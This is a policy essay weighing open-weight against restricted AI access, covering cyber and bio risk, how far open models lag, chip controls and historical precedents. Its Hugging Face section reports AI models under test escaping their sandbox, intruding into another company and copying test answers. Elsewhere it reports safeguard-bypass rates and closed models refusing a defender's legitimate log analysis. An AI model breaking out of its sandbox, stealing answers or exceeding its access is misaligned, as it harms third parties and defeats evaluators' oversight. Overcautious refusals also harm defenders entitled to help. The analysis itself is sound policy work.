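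Advocates without models to sell disagree too. Techdirt (2026), a technology news site, argues that restricting open weights would only ensure that the world builds its software on foreign models. The Manhattan Institute, which usually favours free markets, would require companies that want antitrust protection to publish models on a schedule, and openly calls this a market intervention. The signatories of the ARI letter range from Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Their shared distrust of AI companies seems to explain their agreement better than party politics does.

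Survey research supports a link between worldview and opinions on AI regulation. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers taking an online master's degree in computer science. Individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology all helped to explain people's attitudes. Expecting AI to be beneficial affected people's support for using it but not their views on governing it. The technology workers were more supportive of using AI than the public was, but no more supportive of regulating it.

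These are correlations, and the survey asked about six applications of AI rather than about who should hold a model's weights. Someone's values might shape their view of access directly, or indirectly by shaping how dangerous they think AI is. A survey experiment could separate these two effects by giving everyone the same description of the cyber model's risks and varying only whether a company, a government agency or a citizens' assembly would decide on its release.

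## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

How dangerous open access looks depends heavily on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, which is called the offence-defence balance. If a model can find holes in a hospital's software, both criminals and the hospital can use it. Who gains more depends on how hard it is to find a weakness, how fast defenders can repair it, how many targets they have to protect, and whether one successful attack is enough to cause a disaster.

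### Why software and biology differ

AI makes it easier for everyone to find software flaws, but defenders benefit only from the flaws they repair. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Defenders search it with an AI model and repair some of the flaws they find. Attackers then search it with an equally good model. The table assumes that each side's findings are independent of the other's.

| Share of the flaws that each side finds | Flaws attackers can use if defenders repair everything they found | Flaws attackers can use if defenders repair 30% of what they found |
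|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 43 |
| 90% | 9 | 66 |

The formula is 100 × p × (1 − r × p), where p is the share of flaws each side finds and r is the share of their finds that defenders repair. As models improve, defenders who repair everything they find are worse off at first, but eventually attackers find almost no unrepaired flaws. Defenders who repair 30% of what they find are worse off with every improvement in the models. In practice, people using the same model will often find the same flaws, which would lower every number in the table.

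A fix also has to reach the people who run the program. Publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who installs it late may be in more danger than before it was published. Uren reports that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain and three allies warned that AI is shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack.

Defenders usually have many targets to protect. If an organisation has 1,000 computers and each independently has a 99.9% chance of withstanding an attack, there is a 63% chance that at least one won't. But the organisation can usually disconnect that computer, restore its data and carry on.

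Biological attacks are much harder to stop than cyberattacks, though they are also harder to start. A software fix costs nothing to copy and can reach millions of machines within hours, whereas a vaccine takes months to develop and test, and then people have to manufacture and inject billions of doses. A contagious pathogen also spreads by itself, so one release can be enough. But making a pathogen takes materials, equipment and practical skill, while a hacker needs only a computer.

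### The Hugging Face intrusion

In early July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well some of its models could attack software. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes the test as 898 tasks based on real flaws in popular programs. In each task, the model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. When researchers published the test in May, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved 120, while most other models had solved fewer than 15.

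OpenAI (2026) explains that it wanted to know the most its models could do, so it reduced their tendency to refuse and left off the filters its customers face. GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased prototype escaped through a flaw in a program that connected the test environment to the outside. Once online, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and copied them from its database.

According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. The models took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. A Hugging Face employee noted that the models ran potentially destructive commands to the company's cloud systems only as simulations. The models also got into four accounts on other services. They used a program that one of Modal Labs' customers had left unsecured, which early reports wrongly described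 as a hack of Modal itself.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* on 16 July 2026, before it knew who the attacker was. Its alert system, which uses AI to separate real threats from routine activity, had flagged the break-in. The attacker had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that the attacker had tampered with the public models it hosts.

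Staff then had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attacker had done. They tried closed models first, but the logs were full of attack code, and the safety filters on those models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused a large part of the work. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. This took hours instead of the usual days, and did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

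Over the weekend of 18 July, OpenAI's employees began to see signs that their models had escaped, and the company announced the escape on 21 July. It has since shut down the prototype and given Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted cyberdefenders.

### What the intrusion supports

The attack on Hugging Face gives advocates of open access a strong example. The company needed help quickly, the best-known closed models refused much of the work, and an open model did it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). His business depends on open models, but the closed models' refusals support the case for open access regardless.

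Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East argues that trusted-access programmes can't cover every future victim of an attack, because nobody can list them in advance. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shares its Mythos models, covered about 150 organisations chosen because they defend networks or run critical infrastructure. Hugging Face was in neither group. OpenAI's programme now includes it, but that won't help the next victim. Yadav adds that a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta has almost no route into such programmes.

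A developer could solve part of this problem by giving victims access to a closed model without the filters within an hour of an attack, since such a model could have analyzed the same logs. The victim would still have to send stolen passwords and other secrets to an outside company, and trust that company to respond on weekends. Running a large open model requires hardware and skilled staff, which Hugging Face had but most hospitals don't.

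The incident provides little evidence about whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall, since only the defender used one. GLM-5.2 also did not stop the attack on its own, because Hugging Face's alerts had already exposed the attack. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

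David Sacks wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. This argument is good for tasks like reading logs, but weaker for the most advanced attacks, because the Chinese models were less capable. The US evaluation centre CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to be similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. An unrestricted Fable 5 could have given attackers capabilities that GLM-5.2 could not.

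The incident is stronger evidence against banning Americans from using Chinese models. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that such a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused. He asks policymakers to test whether American models are useful to working defenders, and how useful, instead of assuming that they are.

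People who favour control can point out that models with reduced safeguards broke into an established technology company although nobody had asked them to. If OpenAI had published the prototype's weights, anyone with enough hardware could have run it with reduced safeguards, and a criminal would not have limited the destructive commands to simulations. But public access to the models played no part in this attack.

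Advocates of resilience can point out that the victim's own defences ended the attack, though this took about four days, including a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day. Advocates of public decision-making can add that Hugging Face and its users bore the risk of a test they did not know about. But a public vote on which models to release would not have given them a say, because the test was internal.

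### GLM-5.3 and attacks in autumn 2026

Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, in mid-August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had trained it specifically to find software flaws. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower than both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into attacks.

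Z.ai delayed publishing the weights while it carried out safety checks. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai spent about two weeks on checks with vetted security partners, then published the weights under a licence that permits almost any use.

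On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found that GLM-5.3 could build complete, working attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. Simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious people could do, but said it could also help defenders.

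Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others have also rated GLM-5.3 highly. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. The security research firm Irregular had it attempt 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that it completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 never completed the other ten attacks.

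The bypass rates matter less for an open model than for a closed one, because skilled attackers can train away an open model's refusals. Weak refusals mainly help attackers who lack that skill or who use the model through a hosting company.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, replied to Anthropic on 6 October. According to Blanco, he argued that the case for prohibiting open models was weaker because, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it. In the spring, however, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* had conceded that the threat to computer systems was more tangible than earlier fears about open models.

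A month is a short time, however, and attackers don't usually disclose which model they used. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 log entries but could not identify the model used in the attack on it. The lack of attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 is therefore weak evidence that attackers aren't using it.

Some were interested in its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get the model to help them. That month, the security company Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend to defenders who wanted something close to a frontier model. Forlini reports that in July the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent.

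Better evidence came on 24 November, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not a new kind of attack. The centre said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

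This finding counts against the idea that open models help only defenders. It also counts against relying on closed models, since attackers bought access to ones that were supposed to be controlled. But a company that finds a resold account can at least close it and study what the buyer did. The newsletter Resilient Cyber similarly argued that the US government's temporary ban on Anthropic's models in June left the dangerous ability available but took away America's chance to watch people use it.

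Good security practice would have stopped most attacks, which is encouraging for organisations that follow it. It is less encouraging for a small clinic that has never installed its updates, and such targets become worth an attacker's time when attacks take less effort.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues say that its members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is strong evidence that restricted access can help defenders, because they could begin work months before attackers had an open model of similar ability. But someone still has to confirm each flaw, write a repair and get users to install it, and Aspen Digital concluded that the new models had not made repairs any faster.

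Z.ai's results suggest that an open model can do comparable work. The company said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). Of these, 1,097 were of medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old. Wide access to AI could help volunteers find such flaws in their own projects, but it would also let anyone else look for them.

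Security researchers found two critical flaws in PHP with the help of models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). An estimated 70% of websites use this programming language. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, but word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before website owners installed the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

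Five days after the repairs came out, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks. This was a success for defenders, who found the flaws first and had repairs ready within days of the leak. It depended on website owners acting quickly and on some being able to restrict their sites temporarily, whereas a hospital can't take its patient records offline as easily.

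### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a model is the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Suppose criminals break into 100 companies a month, and publishing a new model would raise this to 110. The marginal risk is ten break-ins a month. If defenders could use the same model to prevent 15 a month, publishing it would reduce monthly break-ins by five overall.

Estimates of marginal risk depend on what the model is compared with. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the same flaws as Mythos without such a model. The security firm Aisle said that its own AI system outperformed Mythos in several tests. These comparisons make Mythos look less dangerous in the hands of an expert. For a teenager with no training, the right comparison is with what they could do before, and the difference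 could be large.

Comparisons with other open models also lower the estimate. Before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, attackers could already download GLM-5.2, whose safeguards allowed it to help build attacks, according to CAISI. They could also get Kimi K3, which CAISI found to be better than GLM-5.2 at building attacks. The marginal risk of GLM-5.3 is therefore only the risk added by its improvement over these models. Marginal risk is the right measure for judging Z.ai's decision, but a series of small increases can still add up to a large danger.

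Developers sometimes argue that a rival would soon publish a similar model anyway. If so, publishing first adds only the harm done before the rival's release. The argument is valid when such a rival exists, as one often does in 2026. But several developers can each use it to excuse a release that none of them would have made alone.

Restrictions can also be judged by how much difference they make. When Fable refused to read Hugging Face's logs, it delayed a defender and prevented hardly any harm, since an attacker has little need for a summary of a past attack. Refusing to build a new attack that no open model can build prevents more harm and hinders most defenders less. Filters that judged requests this way would be more useful than ones that react to any attack code. They would also be harder to make, because a defender sometimes needs a working attack to test a repair.

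### Evidence on biological weapons

Researchers have measured marginal risk most directly in biology. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. In a real laboratory, they attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus. About 5% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without it, which was not a significant difference.

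The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6. Only about nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect.

The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. A model can explain a procedure well and still not help much if the person contaminates the samples. The result is much weaker evidence about current models, which are almost a year and a half newer, or about people who already have some training.

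Newer evidence comes mostly from the developers' own tests. OpenAI treats its recent models as having "High capability" in biology and gives them additional safeguards, according to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), published in the same month as the trial. In September, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treated that model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds, for known types of weapon. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. Zvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

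These classifications are partly precautions. They show that developers take the danger seriously, but not how many novices would succeed in a laboratory today. Repeating the trial with the models of late 2026 would be far more informative.

In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines, as an example of how slow biological defence can be. The programme only partly supports his point. Regulators authorised the first vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but producing enough doses and getting them to most of the world took years.

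Even a much faster response could be too late. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every week will reach about two million cases after 100 days. Defences already in place, such as stockpiled masks and filtered air, work from the first day, so the claim that defence takes years is true of vaccines but not of every defence.

Amodei's claim that attackers could soon work quickly is less certain. The trial found no evidence of this among novices in 2025, but Amodei was writing about more capable models than those used in the trial. He also says that rigorous testing should settle the question.

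If he is right, safeguards on closed models would help only as long as no open model had the same ability. The essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* objects that nearly all the defences Amodei has proposed depend on attackers not having the weights.

Restricting the most dangerous biological abilities would also hinder defenders less than a similar restriction in cybersecurity. Relatively few companies and laboratories develop vaccines or study dangerous pathogens, and governments already know most of them, so a trusted-access programme could give them access. In cybersecurity, almost every organisation with a computer has to defend itself against hackers, and many will not know they need a capable model until someone has broken in.

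## How long access can be restricted, and at what cost

Safeguards on a closed model stop protecting people from a dangerous ability once an open-weight model has it too. In 2026, open-weight models have usually gained such abilities two to seven months after closed models, depending on the ability and how researchers measure the lag.

### How far behind open models are

The shortest estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones come from tests of general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis and looked for the first publicly available closed model to match or beat it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days.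 The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Most estimates for cybersecurity are longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated the lag from an index of hacking tests by the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind that estimate. In October the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

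The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on short tests of single skills. It was nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) later found the two models about equal on three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so that lag was about five months.

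### Why the figures differ and what they miss

Part of the difference between three months and six to seven months is due to timing. Epoch AI made its cyber estimate about seven weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3 and before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. Measured on the day GLM-5.3 was released, the lag would have been nearly two months shorter. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public could use, whereas Epoch AI includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations.

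Models also have different strengths. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure, but Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% in a British and American assessment of hacking ability, while top US models averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.2 was closer to the closed models in cybersecurity than in overall ability. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, two months older than the one it matched in cybersecurity. Open models are therefore not always furthest behind in cybersecurity, and a government can't use a general index to predict when a particular danger will become widely available.

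The estimated lag between open and closed models also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI estimated that the general lag averaged four months over the first five months of 2026. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if random variation in the test data could plausibly explain the difference in their scores. When it required the open model to score higher, the average rose to six months.

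Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. And the leading companies have models they haven't released. Mantell and Stewart add that when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, the open ones struggled even with well-defined tasks, which the best closed models handled fairly well. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results, so they can't be used to estimate how far behind open models are in biology.

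Open models can fall further behind closed ones in ability even if the lag in months stays the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. If that length doubles every 5.5 months, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones. If it doubled every three months, the same lag would make them 2.8 times as long.

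### Independent training and chip controls

A rival can always try to train a comparable model itself. This gets easier with time because, as Toner argues, the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Sometimes the rival doesn't need to train a new base model. Blanco quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the first and usually most expensive stage. Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2's weights, so any other company with enough computing power could have attempted something similar.

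Chip controls are the main way to slow independent training. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Despite this roughly sevenfold American advantage, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average since 2023, though never by less than four. It is hard to tell how much of that lag the controls caused, because American companies were already ahead and had more money.

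Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres without importing them. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, issued a rule to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre has needed a licence if the centre provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or their foreign subsidiaries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Most American companies operating in those countries are exempt but have reporting duties.

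The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If Moonshot were the only open developer, and each of its models came out two months behind the frontier, then with releases every six months the lag would grow from two months to eight before each new model, an average of five. With yearly releases, it would grow from two months to fourteen, an average of eight. The rule could therefore add about three months to the average lag even if it didn't affect each model's quality. Other developers' releases would shorten the lag, and Chinese companies may find loopholes or use more Chinese chips.

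Chip controls do little, however, about people who only want to run a model that someone else has already published.

### Distillation, theft and published methods

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models (training on their outputs) on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

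Both sides are right that the technique is common. They disagree about whether companies broke OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of access, and about how much those companies gained. GLM-5.3 is some evidence for the view that they gained less. It came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks, but Z.ai is unlikely to have trained it on that model's outputs, because Anthropic had given access only to selected organisations. This doesn't settle the question, since Z.ai could still have used outputs from other American models that were on public sale.

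A company can make distillation harder by hiding its model's reasoning, limiting how many questions each customer can ask and checking who its customers are. But a rival who wants a million answers can spread the questions over 1,000 accounts. Each account would ask about 33 questions a day for a month, which looks like ordinary use. Limits strict enough to stop this would also affect many honest customers.

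Theft could eliminate the lag for whoever gets the weights. Better security in data centres, fewer employees with access, and monitoring of large file transfers would make theft harder. A state that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so theft matters more for competition between governments than for criminal use, unless the thief publishes or sells the weights.

Access through published methods is the hardest to restrict. OpenAI did not explain in detail how it had trained its first reasoning model, o1, but DeepSeek released a comparable open model, R1, 130 days later by Raschka's count, and described its own method in a paper. Once a company shows that something is possible, its rivals know which kind of research is worth funding. Companies can publish less and try to stop employees from taking secrets to competitors, but this secrecy also deprives outside researchers of results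 they could check or use to make models safer.

### Limits on hosting after publication

After publication, a government could still require the companies that host a large model to verify customers, filter requests or stop offering it.

Rules for hosts work only until a much smaller model has the same ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year or less. If large open models catch up after six months and small ones after twelve, the rules could delay some users by up to six months. They would mostly affect people without the money or skill to rent machines and install the model themselves. Hosts in other countries might ignore them. Price is not much of an obstacle. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2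 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open, compared with $85 for the closed models in its comparison.

### What a delay is worth

The benefit of delaying an open model by a few months depends on how long defenders need. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability, defenders start work that day, and an open model with the same ability appears six months later. If the defences take twelve months to build, society is exposed for six months. Delaying the open model by another three months cuts the exposure to three. If the defences take five years, the same delay reduces the exposure from 54 months to 51.

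The last two columns of the table assume a 1% chance of a serious attack in each month of exposure.

| Time defences need | Exposure with a six-month lag | Exposure with a nine-month lag | Chance of an attack, six-month lag | Chance of an attack, nine-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | None | 0% | 0% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 6% | 3% |
| 5 years | 54 months | 51 months | 42% | 40% |

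In the five-year case, the delay still lowers the risk by about two percentage points, which could matter a great deal if the attack might kill millions. But nearly all the danger remains, so the delay is not a solution.

Defences also start working before they are complete. If the monthly risk falls steadily as defenders progress, a three-month delay in the twelve-month case reduces the total risk by about three quarters instead of half, because it removes the months in which the defences are weakest. In the five-year case it reduces the total by about 11%. All these gains disappear if defenders respond to the delay by starting three months later.

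Some defences take much less than a year, such as delivering security fixes to users sooner after publishing them. In an experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet delivered, and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Faster delivery would give attackers less time to do this, whichever models they have. Other defences take years, such as replacing old equipment in hospitals and water plants or installing air filters in most public buildings.

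People who favour open access should therefore either accept that a short delay can be valuable when defenders are using it, or show that publication would speed up the defence enough to compensate. In the twelve-month case, half the work remains when the open model appears. If publication brought in enough extra help to double the pace, defenders would finish in three months instead of six. A three-month delay without the extra help would also leave three months of exposure. Doing both would reduce the exposure to six weeks.

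The case for control is strongest when defences are nearly ready and the restriction can be temporary. If defences are five years away, people who favour control have more reason to want a lasting restriction but less chance of maintaining one, because the ability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. They need to explain how they would keep extending the lag as well as how they would delay one release.

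The example gives advocates of resilience a reason to spend money on building defences faster. Completing a five-year defence in four years removes twelve months of exposure, four times as much as the delay does. People who want the public to decide should consult it before the dangerous model exists, because a citizens' assembly that met over several months, as Ireland's did, could use up the entire lag.

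### Nuclear weapons and encryption

Governments have tried before to stop dangerous technologies from spreading. Controls on nuclear technology have lasted for decades with partial success, but the United States largely abandoned its controls on encryption within about ten years of the first widely used free programs.

Nuclear control worked mainly because bomb material was hard to obtain, not because designs were secret. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists to design a nuclear bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in less than three years. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a state to make a bomb. Inspectors can measure and seal stocks of this size, and the plants that produce them are large and expensive.

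Even so, guarding the material was not enough. David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) describes how Iraq accepted inspections but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. They had mainly checked the sites and materials Iraq declared. In 1997 the agency adopted a new agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that accept it. Diplomacy also mattered. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise to work towards disarmament. American pressure and security guarantees helped persuade South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, including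 North Korea, which left the treaty and then tested a bomb.

Encryption had no such material to guard. American rules in the 1990s treated strong encryption software as a munition and generally limited the keys in mass-market exports to 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 university computers. People abroad could get strong encryption anyway. Philip Zimmermann's program PGP had spread over the internet since 1991, and because the rules did not cover printed books, its supporters published the code as books, shipped them to Europe and scanned the code back into a computer.

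Steven Levy's *Crypto* (2001) also recounts the government's attempt to promote the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but allowed officials with legal authority to obtain the keys. Privacy advocates and companies objected, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to evade its surveillance feature. Software companies complained that they were losing foreign customers, and some courts held that computer code was protected speech. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the export restrictions.

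The controls still probably delayed the wide use of strong encryption by years, because companies that didn't want to maintain two versions of a product often sold everyone the weaker one. They also left a security weakness that outlasted them. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade encryption, which programmers had never removed.

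AI resembles each precedent at a different stage.

| | Nuclear weapons | Encryption in the 1990s | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone needs to make it | Rare material and large plants | A programmer and a computer | Thousands of advanced chips, data and skilled staff |
| What another copy costs | As much material as the first | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, though running a large model takes expensive chips |
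| How widely honest people use it | Civilian reactors and medicine, mostly under inspection | In nearly every business | In nearly every business |
| Whether it can cause great harm directly | Yes | No, but it can hide criminals' messages | Possibly, by helping with cyberattacks or pathogens |

Before a model is published, the nuclear comparison is more useful than the encryption one, because inspectors could find large data centres and states could bargain over inspections, as they did over uranium. But chips limit AI less firmly than nuclear material limits bombs, since a given ability requires fewer chips every year. After publication, AI is much closer to encryption, because foreign suppliers exist and honest users greatly outnumber criminals.

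Restricting AI could still be worthwhile even though encryption controls failed. Nobody can train a frontier model alone the way one programmer could write PGP. Strong encryption also turned out to make most people safer, which might not be true of a published model that could help make a pathogen.

### The costs of restriction

Restricting access requires checking who the users are. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't immediately verify every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. To keep serving Americans, it would have had to collect proof of citizenship from all of them. A leak of those records could itself do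 harm, and some people would stop asking about their health or politics if they had to identify themselves first.

How much surveillance is needed depends on what officials restrict. Monitoring the few dozen organisations that can train a frontier model affects hardly anyone's privacy, but Toner warns that restricting access to a fixed level of capability becomes more invasive the longer the restriction lasts.

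Restricting access also hinders research, because some safety work requires the weights themselves. AISI says its Model Transparency team uses open models for this. A developer could lend weights to approved researchers under secure conditions, but a student with an unusual idea is less likely to get approval than an established laboratory. With a three-month delay, such a student would lose only three months with the newest model, while a permanent restriction could prevent the work altogether.

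Defenders lose the difference between the restricted model and the best one they can already use. This loss was large for Hugging Face in July, when closed models refused to analyse its logs, but would have been small with trusted access. Price also matters to volunteers who maintain free software. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid about $6 per task with the open GLM-5.2 and $15 with the closed Opus 4.6.

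Many valuable uses of open models don't need frontier abilities. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language. A short delay in open access to the few most capable models would hardly affect these users, but a general ban on open weights would take away the tools they depend on.

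## Whether those who control access can be trusted

Even a restriction that lasts a few weeks gives whoever imposes it power over everyone who relies on the model. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic each used such power over Claude Fable 5, and neither gave a good explanation beforehand.

### Three weeks in June

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directed several departments to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for testing AI models. A developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose those partners. The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, would decide which models were powerful enough, using a classified test of their hacking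 abilities. By its own terms, this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

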